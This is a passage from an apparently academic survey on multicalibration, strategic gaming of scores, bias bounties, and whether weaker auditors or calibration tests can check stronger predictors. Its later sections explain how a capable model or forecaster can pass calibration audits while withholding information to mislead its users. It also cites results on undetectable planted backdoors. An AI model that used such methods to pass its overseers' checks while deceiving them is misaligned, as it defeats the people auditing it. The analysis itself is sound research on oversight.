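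The damage can also fall unevenly. Suppose half of each band belongs to a richer group and half to a poorer one, and only the richer group can afford to change its records. All 250 movers are from the richer group. Everyone in that group now has a score of 0.8 but the group repays at a rate of 0.6, while poorer people in the upper band still repay at 0.8. No test on the old data could have revealed this gap, because the two groups had the same repayment rate in each band.

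If the lender recalibrates on the new records without using group membership, the upper band's score falls to 0.67 and the lender refuses everyone, including 250 people in the poorer group who changed nothing and would repay at a rate of 0.8. Recalibrating within each group would restore their score of 0.8, but it would give everyone in the richer group a score of 0.6, including the 250 who would repay at a rate of 0.8.

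Query access would have helped only a little. An auditor could have found, for example, that opening three accounts raises a score from 0.4 to 0.8. But people who already had those accounts repaid at a rate of 0.8, so the old records would have supported the predictor. To foresee the gap, the auditor would have had to know what the accounts cost and who could afford them.

### Shifts that multicalibration can absorb

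A change in the mix of applicants is not always harmful. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) study a researcher who has data from one population, such as the patients of one hospital, and wants to estimate an average outcome in others. The usual method, propensity scoring, compares the two populations and reweights the original data to resemble the new one, which requires a new model for every target. They show that a single predictor can do nearly as well for all the targets if it passes the right tests on the original data. They call this condition multicalibration, but the version they use is multiaccuracy.

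Let w(x) be the factor by which people with features x become more or less common, and suppose it never exceeds B. If the repayment rate of people with features x stays the same, the average error after the shift is

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) · (y − p(x))]

= B · E_old[(w(x)/B) · (y − p(x))].

The function w(x)/B lies between 0 and 1. If it is in the test class, the last expectation is at most ε in absolute value, so the average error after the shift is at most Bε. The earlier arithmetic for small groups is a special case, because restricting the population to a group that makes up 2% of it means reweighting with B = 50.

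By the same bound, the builder needs a tolerance of ε/B on the original data to keep the error after the shift below ε, so larger shifts require a smaller tolerance. The limit on the number of repairs then grows with B², and so does Kim and Perdomo's bound on the size of a predictor that must withstand such shifts.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on two American health surveys of about 20,000 adults each. The share who died within 15 years was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, mostly because the surveys sampled different mixes of people. Using the first survey's average to estimate the second's was therefore off by 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest to 1.1, and a random forest with multiaccuracy repair to 0.5. The repaired forest did badly on people aged 18 to 24, of whom only 2.2% died. Its estimate was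 off by 1.8 points, slightly worse than using the first survey's average for that age group. Because the group was about 14% of the sample, this error amounts to a discrepancy of only about 0.2 points when averaged over the whole sample.

A second experiment estimated voting rates under artificial shifts of increasing strength. When the shift followed a logistic model, a predictor repaired with linear tests kept a low error, but one repaired with decision trees did not. The trees worked well when the shift followed a decision tree. The bound requires the scaled weights to be in the test class, and this requirement mattered in the experiment.

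### Why gaming breaks the bound

In the example, the upper band grows from 500 people to 750 and the lower band shrinks from 500 to 250. The weights are 1.5 and 0.5, so B is 1.5. The predictor was exactly right on the old data, so the bound implies an average error of zero after the shift. The actual error is −0.1, because the scores predict 700 repayments but only 600 occur.

The derivation fails at its first equality if people raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. That equality relies on an assumption, stated by Kim and colleagues, that people with the same features repay at the same rate before and after the shift. The assumption holds if the movers improve fully, since they then repay at the same rate as everyone else with their new features. The lender sees the same 750 and 250 applications in both cases, and cannot tell which has happened until loans come due.

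*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) restates universal adaptability with the same restriction to shifts in the features. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) also allows the outcome rate for given features to change, but the tests must depend on the outcome as well as the person. The class of tests must include the factor by which each combination of features and outcome becomes more or less common. In the example, repaid loans in the upper band become 1.25 times as common and defaults 2.5 times as common. The test with these weights requires a score of 0.67 for that band, while the ordinary test requires 0.8, so no score based on the band alone can pass both. The builder would need another feature that separates the movers from the rest, and would have to anticipate the gaming to write the test.

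### Who can afford to move

A decision-maker who expects gaming can raise the cut-off so that only qualified people find it worthwhile to reach. This can work very well if everyone faces the same costs for changing their data. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which means roughly that each set of features has its own cost, however a person arrived at it, as with buying extra books. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

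The result is different when the same change to the data is harder for one group than for another. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study this case for a decision-maker who must use one rule for both groups. Their motivating example is the SAT, an American university admissions test, for which richer students can buy preparation courses that teach test-taking tricks.

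Suppose original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, people with at least 0.5 are qualified, and admission is worth 1 to everyone. Raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so admission is worth an increase of up to 0.2 in the advantaged group and 0.1 in the disadvantaged group. The last two columns use Milli and colleagues' measure of social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be admitted, whether or not they choose to bear it.

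| Published cut-off | Unqualified but admitted | Qualified but rejected | Burden, advantaged group | Burden, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% of the advantaged group, 10% of the disadvantaged | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% of the advantaged group | Nobody | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.65 | 5% of the advantaged group | 5% of the disadvantaged group | 0.1125 | 0.225 |
| 0.7 | Nobody | 10% of the disadvantaged group | 0.2 | 0.4 |

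Any cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 makes fewer errors than one outside that range. Within the range, every wrongly admitted person belongs to the advantaged group and every wrongly rejected person to the disadvantaged group. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in general for a single score, and for several features if costs are linear. The decision-maker in their model already knows everyone's costs and the true standard for each group, so better data would not remove the errors.

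Subsidies for the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the decision-maker has chosen a cut-off of 0.6 and then covers half of the disadvantaged group's costs. Both groups can now raise their scores by 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.7 classifies everyone correctly. But even with the subsidy, the average cost to a qualified person in the disadvantaged group rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and nobody in that group gains. The advantaged group also loses, since some of its members are no longer admitted and others bear higher costs. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can benefit only the decision-maker, and add that in many such cases everyone would have preferred a world in which nobody could manipulate their features.

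Milli and colleagues show that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over the cut-off set without accounting for gaming increases the social burden. If one group's costs are κ times the other's and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the lower-cost group's burden. The gap therefore widens as the cut-off rises, in this example from 0 to 0.2. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden case by case. For example, an aid agency has to limit false claims after a natural disaster, but people in real need may be the least able to pay for changes to their data.

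A study of 301,536 American credit scores illustrates this. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off adds more to the burden on Black borrowers who repay, even if gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. The study assumed, rather than measured, the difficulty of raising a score, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

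### Learning when people respond

Cohen and colleagues ask how much harder it is to learn a good rule when people respond to it. They assume that each person can switch to at most k other sets of features, and that switching doesn't change the true label. In the basic setting, the learner knows the possible moves and sees the original features. Any class of rules that is learnable from ordinary data then remains learnable, but the learner needs about log k times as many records. When k is 1,000, log k is about 10, using base 2. Without a limit on moves, even very simple classes can become unlearnable.

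Less information can make learning much harder. If people arrive one at a time and the learner sees their features only after publishing a rule, the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to k instead of log k. These results cover only the data needed. Computation can also be an obstacle, as Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The guarantees concern overall accuracy, so a rule that meets them could still make all its mistakes in one subgroup.

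A limited search of papers from January 2025 onwards found none that study multicalibration or omniprediction when people change their data. Recent work on omniprediction, such as Noarov and Roth's, assumes a fixed population.

The proof that the repair algorithm stops assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed, but gaming changes them. In the two-band example, the first repair after the gaming lowers the upper band's score to 0.67, so the lender stops lending. Nobody then changes their data to join that band, and its repayment rate among the next applicants returns to 0.8. The next repair raises the score to 0.8, so lending and gaming resume. Each repair is correct for the data it uses, but the algorithm never stops.

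## What happens to groups the tests do not cover?

Gaming makes a predictor fail by changing people's data after the audit. A predictor can also be wrong about people whose data never change, if no test in the class picks them out.

### A pattern just outside the class

Suppose everyone has 20 independent yes/no attributes, each of which is "yes" for half the population. The outcome occurs exactly when an even number of three particular attributes are "yes". A predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5.

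The class contains every group defined by at most two attributes. There are 801 such groups, made up of the whole population, 40 groups with one attribute fixed and 760 with two, and each is one test. Fixing two attributes leaves at least one of the three free, and a free attribute is equally likely to make the count odd or even. The outcome rate is therefore exactly 0.5 in all 801 groups, and the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated for the class.

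But anyone who knows the pattern can predict each person's outcome with certainty from the three attributes. Suppose a lender gains 1.5 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. At a score of 0.5, it expects to gain 0.25 per loan, so it lends to everyone. A broker who knows the pattern could send it 1,000 applicants who will all default. The lender would expect a profit of 250 but lose 1,000.

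Allowing tests on three attributes would expose this pattern, but not one that depends on four. More generally, Casacuberta and colleagues state that if the outcome depends in this way on k attributes, the constant score passes every test on fewer than k. Tests that combine more attributes also cover smaller groups, whose errors can fall within the tolerance.

| Attributes in the pattern | Groups in a class that reaches it | Largest discrepancy in any group |
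|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,921 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 87,441 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 3,064,209 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 320,420,753 | 0.0005 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, a predictor that misses a pattern in six binary attributes passes tests on three million groups, even though these include the 64 groups defined by those attributes. Each of the 64 contains only 1/64 of the population, so its discrepancy stays below the tolerance even when the error within the group is large. A single test of a different kind, which equals 1 when a person has an even number of the six attributes and −1 when the number is odd, would have a discrepancy of 0.5.

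Patterns with no simple description are even harder to detect. Suppose a separate coin toss permanently fixed the outcome for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of the 20 binary attributes. At a tolerance of 0.004, a constant score of one half would almost certainly pass on all 3.5 billion groups that can be defined by fixing any number of attribute values.

The hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 and *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) generalises, describes where a class's predictions fail when the recorded attributes determine outcomes. If no vote among a moderate number of rules from the class gets 90% of outcomes right, then there is a part of the population, at least 20% of it, on which every rule in the class does barely better than a coin toss. (In the formal statement, people can belong to this part to a fractional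 degree.) For the 801 groups above, this part is the whole population.

### Why the class cannot contain everything

One limit on which groups the tests can cover is computational. Kearns and colleagues (2017) prove this by treating an audit as a prediction problem. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Guessing "accepted" for members of that group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 62% of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently from the rest. An auditor who never missed such a group could therefore solve the weak agnostic learning problem for every population. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes/no attributes or cut-offs on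 weighted sums.

The equivalence between learning and auditing holds for each population separately, so a method that learns well on a particular lender's data also audits well there. This is reassuring when errors arise by accident, but less so when the builder can choose them, because a builder who wants to hide an error will prefer patterns that ordinary methods miss.

The amount of data sets the other limit. By a standard statistical bound, about 2,100 records are enough to check the constant score on all 801 groups to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. By the same bound, checking it on every possible set of attribute combinations takes about 145 million records. If the records are so detailed that everyone is unique, no sample is large enough. Kearns and colleagues criticise a 2016 attempt to audit all possible subgroups because it risks finding groups that exist only in the sample.

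A dishonest builder faces even fewer obstacles. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient inspection can find certain planted behaviour.

### Bias bounties

A bias bounty pays outsiders who find groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs, so nobody has to fix the class of groups in advance. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a scheme in which anyone may submit a group, however complicated, together with a model that makes fewer errors on it. Requiring a better model separates fixable mistakes from cases that are hard for any model, such as partly covered faces in face recognition.

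1. On held-out records, multiply the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error rate.
2. Accept the submission if the product is at least three-quarters of a chosen tolerance ε.
3. If it is accepted, use the new model for everyone in the group and the old model for everyone else.

Each accepted submission lowers the overall error rate by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε of them, or 20 at a tolerance of 0.1. In the example with 20 attributes, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is wrong half the time. One participant who had worked out the pattern could submit the whole population and the correct rule, and the updated model would make no errors. But if every participant searched only pairs of attributes, they would find no more than the original auditor did.

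Participants learn only whether the organiser accepted their submission, which limits how far they can tailor later submissions to the held-out records. The number of records needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. At a tolerance of 0.1, the bound requires about 690,000 records for 1,000 submissions and 1.1 million for a million submissions. These are worst-case figures, but they are large for an organisation smaller than a bank.

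Small groups do badly under the scheme. At a tolerance of 0.1, a group with less than 7.5% of the population cannot qualify, even if its error rate falls from 100% to zero. A tolerance of 0.01 lowers that minimum to 0.75% but requires 1,000 times as many records. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying in proportion to the product that determines whether a group qualifies, which is its share of the population times the reduction in its error rate. This lets the organiser cap the total payment in advance, but it also makes large groups the most profitable to look for.

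Groups can overlap, so a later submission may undo an earlier improvement. After each update, the scheme checks whether an older version of the model did better on any group it has already accepted, and if so restores that version for the group. This keeps the group's error rate from rising more than ε/s above the lowest rate it has had, where ε is the tolerance and s is the group's share of the population. For a group with a 10% share and a tolerance of 0.1, the allowed rise is 1, which gives no protection because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

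A bounty of this kind also cannot correct for people missing from the data, or for features that nobody collected, because the organiser has no records to check such a claim against. Globus-Harris and colleagues see some value even in failure, because if many people have tried to reduce a group's error and it is still high, the organisation probably needs better data on that group.

Actual bounties have been small. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found five programmes up to late 2024, all short contests run by American organisations. Publicly disclosed prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter ran the first contest in 2021, on an image-cropping tool it had already partly withdrawn, and gave participants one week. Its judges awarded more points for harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected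 that this discourages people from looking for bias against smaller groups, such as trans people.

Kucenko and colleagues want organisers to lower the technical requirements so that people who cannot code can take part. This conflicts with requiring participants to submit a better model, since someone who notices a problem may be unable to build one. An organiser could let participants submit only the group and have its own engineers attempt the model, but participants would then have to trust engineers whose employer may prefer that they not find a better one.

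### Groups learned from the data

An algorithm can also propose the groups. *Scaffolding Sets* aims to find a small collection that includes, for each probability v, the set of people whose true probability is about v. Multicalibration on these sets forces scores to be accurate. Among people in the set with a score of s, a fraction of about v have the outcome, so calibration requires s to be close to v.

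In the example, the two such sets are the people with an even count and those with an odd count. The method builds its groups from a condensed numerical description of each person. It may be able to recover these sets if the description keeps all three attributes, but if the description drops any of them, nothing left in it is related to the outcome. A procedure that selects attributes by how well each predicts the outcome on its own has no basis for keeping any of the three.

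According to the paper, nobody can know when the algorithm has produced the right sets. An auditor can still add the algorithm's groups to a list from other sources, because each group is a valid test even if the collection is incomplete. But the auditor cannot treat a clean result on the learned groups as evidence that the scores are accurate.

### Experts as extra tests

People with experience of the cases may notice things that no test in the class picks up. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, test for this by using multicalibration to divide the population into subsets within which no model in a chosen class correlates noticeably with the outcome. They then check whether an expert's predictions correlate with the outcome inside a subset. If they do, the expert is using something that no model in the class captures.

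Within each subset, a simple regression on the expert's judgement also predicts better than any model in the class. Its squared error is lower by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgement and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect multicalibration. In the 20-attribute example, the judgement of an expert who knew the pattern would have a covariance of 0.25 with the outcome. The guaranteed reduction is then 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is the constant score's entire squared error.

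Alur and colleagues tested the idea by comparing eight algorithms from a public competition with three radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But on 148 of the X-rays, every algorithm predicted the condition in every patient, while the radiologists could partly tell which patients had it.

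| | Patients with the condition, correctly identified | Patients without it, correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All eight algorithms | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

On a standard measure of correlation with the truth, all three radiologists beat every algorithm on this subset. They saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so their advantage came from reading it better. In doing so, they missed between 7% and 27% of the patients who had the condition. For two of the four other conditions studied, at least two of the radiologists also did better on a sizeable minority of patients. The sample was too small to settle the remaining two conditions.

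The study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so any blind spot common to the profession would count in the radiologists' favour. It also compared the algorithms' yes/no answers, and the scores behind them may have separated some of the patients. Newer algorithms might close the gap.

A second experiment used a much larger class. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room, where players solve puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each group had succeeded. Alur and colleagues compared them with a predictor that was multicalibrated for all decision trees up to five levels deep, using 33 features of each photograph. The predictor was right 72.2% of the time and the best set of people 67.3%. But among photographs that the predictor scored similarly, human guesses still correlated with success. So people who are less accurate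 overall can still supply a test that an infinite class lacks. The people saw the whole photograph, so some of what they added may have been missing from the 33 features.

An expert's judgement needs the same scrutiny as any other test. The hospital doctors who reviewed patients for the care programme corrected little of the algorithm's racial bias. With illness as the outcome, the method would have given their judgement little weight, but with cost as the outcome, it could have given it more weight for repeating the bias.

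### Who chooses the class

A company that chooses the tests for its own audit can leave out the groups on which it would fail. Knowing the tests in advance is almost as useful, because the company can then look for a profitable error that none of them detects.

Publishing the class of tested groups does not weaken the protection of groups in it, because the predictor must still pass every test on fresh records. Publication does show the builder which errors the tests would miss, but keeping the class secret helps only a little. If an auditor drew 100 of the 1,140 possible three-attribute patterns at random after the model was final, the sample would include a given hidden pattern about 9% of the time. A computer can check all 1,140 in moments, so sampling makes sense only for classes too large to search, where it is far less likely to find the pattern. Keeping the audit records from the builder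 is more important, because the builder could otherwise fit the model to them.

The builder also influences which inputs the tests can use. In the model of Kearns and colleagues, an auditor may not know that some inputs exist, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. An auditor who can demand a list of inputs has more power than one who can run any test, but only on the inputs the company discloses.

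People who use the scores also have a claim to choose some of the tests. Alur and colleagues describe one doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 and over. The score has to be right for the patients each doctor uses it for. If doctors ignored it in arbitrary ways, only the true probabilities would serve them all. But if their habits are simple enough to list, the builder can add them to the class of tests, and a single score is then close to optimal for every doctor who relies on it for a reasonable share of patients.

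Anyone who exploits a hidden pattern also creates a group that can be tested. Once the lender records which applicants came from the broker, "sent by the broker" becomes a group with an average score of 0.5 and a repayment rate of zero. The lender learns this only after the loans have failed, which is a reason to let people add tests after a model is in use. The people harmed by the errors are the obvious candidates to add them, but Kucenko and colleagues note that companies' usual methods rarely involve those people.

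People can add tests one at a time without forcing the builder to make repairs forever, because the usual limit on repairs still applies, provided that each test gets enough fresh records and the population does not change.

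## Can a weaker auditor check a stronger model?

The limit on repairs holds even if the added tests are much larger than the predictor, where size is again the number of gates in a circuit that computes the test or predictor. This matters when the auditor and the model differ in capability. A builder who wants accurate scores may have to satisfy an auditor with more computing power than the model. An auditor may also face a much more powerful model whose builder wants it to pass the audit without giving good predictions.

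### Passing tests larger than the predictor

The usual repair algorithm produces a predictor larger than its tests. The 2009 theorem behind multiaccuracy, by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, gives a predictor with about 1/ε² times as many gates as the tests. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) proves that a predictor can also pass tests larger than itself. The builder first chooses a growth function G, such as G(s) = 10s or G(s) = s¹⁰⁰, which sets how large the tests may be relative to the predictor. Whatever the true probabilities are, there is then a size s for which some predictor no larger than s passes every test of size G(s) at tolerance ε.

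The proof runs the repair algorithm with a test class that grows along with the predictor.

1. Start with a score of 0.5 for everyone.
2. If the predictor's current size is S, search all tests of size up to G(S). Stop if none has a discrepancy beyond ε.
3. Otherwise, repair the predictor with the test it failed. The new predictor contains that test, so its size is about S + G(S). Return to step 2 with the larger class.

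The earlier argument that repairs must end still applies. After allowing for rounding, it gives at most 1/(3ε²) repairs, however fast the class grows.

If each test is ten times the predictor's size, each repair makes the predictor about 11 times larger. At a tolerance of 0.25 there are at most five repairs, so a predictor that starts with 1,000 gates ends with at most about 161 million. At a tolerance of 0.1 there are at most 33 repairs, and the same predictor ends with at most about 2 × 10³⁷ gates.

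The reason is that larger predictors can be more accurate, but the total gain is limited, so at some size a tenfold increase brings almost no improvement. Dwork and Tankala see a similar idea behind the theorem that large neural networks that minimise their loss are multicalibrated, except possibly at a limited number of sizes.

A test larger than the predictor can contain a copy of it and compute anyone's score, so it can do whatever an auditor with access to scores or queries can do. A predictor that passes sufficiently large tests is therefore multicalibrated once its scores are rounded, though at a looser tolerance.

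### Why it seemed impossible

At least three published arguments had concluded that a predictor must be larger than the tests it passes. In one, Trevisan and colleagues fix the predictor's size, then choose a rule for the outcomes that is slightly too complex for any predictor of that size. No such predictor has a correlation above 0.1 with the outcomes, so all of them fail a test that computes the rule. They also choose the outcomes after the size in their second counterexample. In the third argument, Yi-Hsiu Chen, Kai-Min Chung and Jyun-Jie Liao showed in 2018 that a predictor that uses the tests only as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times.

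Dwork and Tankala avoid the two counterexamples by fixing the outcomes before choosing the size s, so s can depend on the outcomes. If the rule takes a million gates, s can be several million, and a predictor of that size can compute the rule exactly, so no test of any size will find an error. The third argument does not apply because the theorem allows predictors that do more than call tests as black boxes.

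This order limits the theorem's practical use. If a regulator's auditor can run tests of a billion gates, the theorem does not guarantee that a predictor smaller than a billion gates can pass them. It also gives no practical way to find the predictor, because Step 2 searches every test up to a size larger than the predictor, and auditing over rich classes is already too hard in the worst case. The bound on the predictor's size can be absurdly large. For a tolerance of 0.1, tests as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size, and people described by n bits, the theorem guarantees only that the predictor's size is below n to the power of 10³⁰⁰.

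It is therefore an existence theorem, and so far it has been used in proofs. It was already implicit in the construction by Dwork and colleagues for auditors who read the program. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) uses it to characterise which properties of an unknown function a small program can check from a few examples.

### What a larger auditor can certify

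Passing a larger auditor's tests is good evidence of one thing. Suppose the auditor has a rival predictor c, and the tests are large enough to compute both c and p, so that c − p is itself a test. Then

E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − c)²] = 2E[(c − p)(y − p)] − E[(c − p)²] ≤ 2ε.

At a tolerance of 0.01, no competing predictor of that size has an expected squared error more than 0.02 lower than the predictor's, so the auditor could not have built a much better one with the same resources.

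The predictor can still be far from the truth, as in the earlier example of outcomes that look like coin flips to any efficient observer. If no computation smaller than 10¹⁵ gates can predict such outcomes noticeably better than chance, a predictor of a dozen gates that gives everyone 0.5 passes every test of a billion gates. The auditor is about 100 million times larger than the predictor and still misses the errors. Detection depends on the auditor's size relative to the complexity of the pattern in the outcomes, which may be far more complex than either the auditor or the model.

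The theorem is therefore reassuring for an honest builder, because a small model won't necessarily fail an audit just because the auditor is larger. It is less reassuring for the auditor, because a small model that is badly wrong can pass an audit by a much larger auditor.

### Forecasters who know nothing

A separate literature, mostly in economics, is about whether a test can tell an expert from a charlatan. For example, a forecaster announces a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rains, and an inspector later compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass a calibration test with high probability on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

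Their theorem assumes that the forecaster can randomise, and that the weather does not depend on how the random choice turns out. The forecaster needs randomness because an outcome that responds to a predictable forecast can always contradict it, as in the earlier example without a stable forecast. If the forecaster can randomise, adding more calibration tests, such as calibration on odd days or on days after rain, does not solve the inspector's problem. Lehrer (2001) proved that for any countable set of such tests, one forecasting scheme can pass them all in the long run.

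*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves the broader result mentioned earlier. The result requires two assumptions about the test, but it covers almost any test an inspector might want to use.

- It reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days.
- It passes anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, with probability at least 1 − ε.

If the forecaster knows the test, can randomise and has unlimited computing power, some randomised forecasting strategy passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

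The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather, which the forecaster wins by passing. If the forecaster knows the random process the weather follows, they can announce its true probabilities and win with probability at least 1 − ε. A minimax theorem then implies that one random strategy works against every process, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one the weather follows. A charlatan can use this strategy to pass any test designed to avoid rejecting true experts, whatever the weather.

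Letting the inspector wait forever does not help either. Eran Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test in a very general class that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes. Some researchers avoided these results by letting the test also use the forecasts the algorithm would have made if the weather had been different. This requires access to the algorithm, similar to an auditor's right to query a risk tool. However, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) report in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* that these tests are computationally infeasible.

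In most of the audits described so far, unlike in this setting, the auditor draws people at random from one population, and the builder fixes the scores before seeing the audit outcomes. A score of 0.5 for everybody then fails if the outcome rate is 0.3. Independent random draws are also exchangeable, meaning that the order of the outcomes carries no information. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for exchangeable processes that an informed expert is likely to pass and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

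Even so, a builder can pass an ordinary audit knowing very little. In the example with 20 attributes, the builder needed only the overall outcome rate to pass all 801 tests. The theorems about ignorant forecasters apply more directly to a model that updates its predictions as outcomes arrive, as the online algorithms for performative prediction do.

### What limits on computation change

Sandroni's charlatan has to find a strategy for a game with 2ⁿ possible sequences after n days, or more than a billion after 30. Fortnow and Vohra keep both of Sandroni's assumptions about the test but limit the forecaster's computing power.

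Fortnow and Vohra's first theorem gives the inspector somewhat more computing time than the forecaster. An inspector who knows the forecaster's rule can simulate it and write down a sequence in which each day's outcome is one to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most 1/2. After seven days, the forecaster has given the sequence a probability of at most 1/128. The test fails a forecaster only if this sequence occurs and the forecaster had given it a probability below ε, say 0.01. Someone who announces the true probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because they can fail only when the sequence's true probability is below 1%. But if the weather is certain to follow the sequence, the simulated forecaster fails. Fortnow and Vohra extend this to a single test and a single weather process under which every forecaster within a given limit on running time fails once enough days have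 passed.

This is consistent with the existence of supersimulators, because a supersimulator's builder chooses its size after the outcomes are fixed. Fortnow and Vohra instead fix the limit on the forecaster first and then choose the weather, as in the 2009 counterexamples.

In their second theorem, the inspector can be far weaker than the forecaster. The test treats the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 97 and 89. The inspector can easily check the factors by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime. The forecaster fails if the factors in the sequence are correct but it gave them a probability below ε after seeing the number.

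An informed forecaster fails with probability below ε, for the same reason as before. An ignorant forecaster who can pass on every sequence must give the right factors a probability of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by feeding it to the forecaster, drawing each further day's weather at random from its forecasts, and repeating until the right factors appear. With ε at 0.05, this would take about 20 attempts on average. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, and much of cryptography relies on this. The test takes time proportional to the length of the sequence.

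The third theorem replaces factoring with an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker checker by answering random questions. A forecaster who can pass the test without knowing the true probabilities must be able to act as the prover, which requires solving PSPACE-hard problems. These are at least as hard as any problem in NP. Proposals for debate between AI systems also rely on answers being easier to check than to find.

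These theorems overturn the conclusion that every reasonable test is useless, but only in special circumstances. The factoring test passes everybody unless the sequence encodes a factorisation, which real weather never does. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) proves that no universal forecasting method can pass all the efficient checks that depend on forecasts and outcomes, which is a broader result against the charlatan. That result also concerns specially constructed sequences.

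A weak auditor should look for tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A model can pass such a test only if it can solve the problem. Passing does not show that the model's scores are reliable on other tasks, where the auditor has nothing to check them against.

### A forecaster who knows more than it reports

The charlatans in these theorems know too little, but a strong model can also have information that its scores don't reflect. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who knows the true probabilities and has to pass a calibration test. Truthful forecasts pass, but so can other forecasts that give the expert a higher payoff.

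Suppose an adviser earns a fee of 1 for each project that an investor funds. The investor gains 2 on a success and loses 3 on a failure, so it funds any project with a forecast of at least 0.6. Of 1,000 projects, 400 are strong, with a 0.9 chance of success, and 600 are weak, with a 0.3 chance. The adviser can tell them apart. It could forecast 0.9 for the strong projects and 0.3 for the weak ones, or it could hide 400 of the weak projects among the strong ones by forecasting 0.6 for all 800.

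| Adviser's forecasts | Projects funded | Adviser's fees | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for strong projects, 0.3 for weak ones | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.6 for 800 mixed projects, 0.3 for the rest | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The mixed forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 360 of the strong projects and 120 of the weak ones succeed, which is 60% of the 800. The investor's payoff is also zero, as forecast. An auditor who could recognise the 400 hidden projects would find a discrepancy of 0.12, but one with no test that correlates with a project's strength finds nothing.

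The investor does no worse than with the auditor's own rules, because funding everything would lose 300 and funding nothing would earn 0. More generally, multicalibration and omniprediction guarantee decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule the auditor's class can express. The auditor's ability therefore determines how strong the guarantee is. If the model is much more capable than the auditor, its builder can keep the entire benefit of the extra capability, and the model will still pass the audit.

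The audit also provides no evidence of intent. As with the blurred risk scores described earlier, the auditor cannot tell whether the adviser is unable to separate the projects or is able to but does not.

A second capable forecaster can help the auditor. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes cross-calibration, a test by Feinberg and Stewart that checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. If a rival forecasts 0.9 for the strong projects and 0.3 for the weak ones, the auditor can look at the 400 projects that the first adviser rated 0.6 and the rival rated 0.3, see that 120 succeed, and reject the first adviser's forecasts. An expert who reports the true probabilities will pass in the long run, whatever the others do. But the comparison works only if at least one forecaster is informed and truthful, so two models that withhold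 the same information would both pass.

Another approach is to offer the forecaster a contract instead of a test. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) studies contracts whose payments depend on the outcomes, designed so that an expert who can acquire information accepts and a charlatan declines. Such contracts are meant to screen out ignorance, but an adviser with outside interests might accept one and still mislead if the outside fees were larger.

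### Cases the auditor cannot recognise

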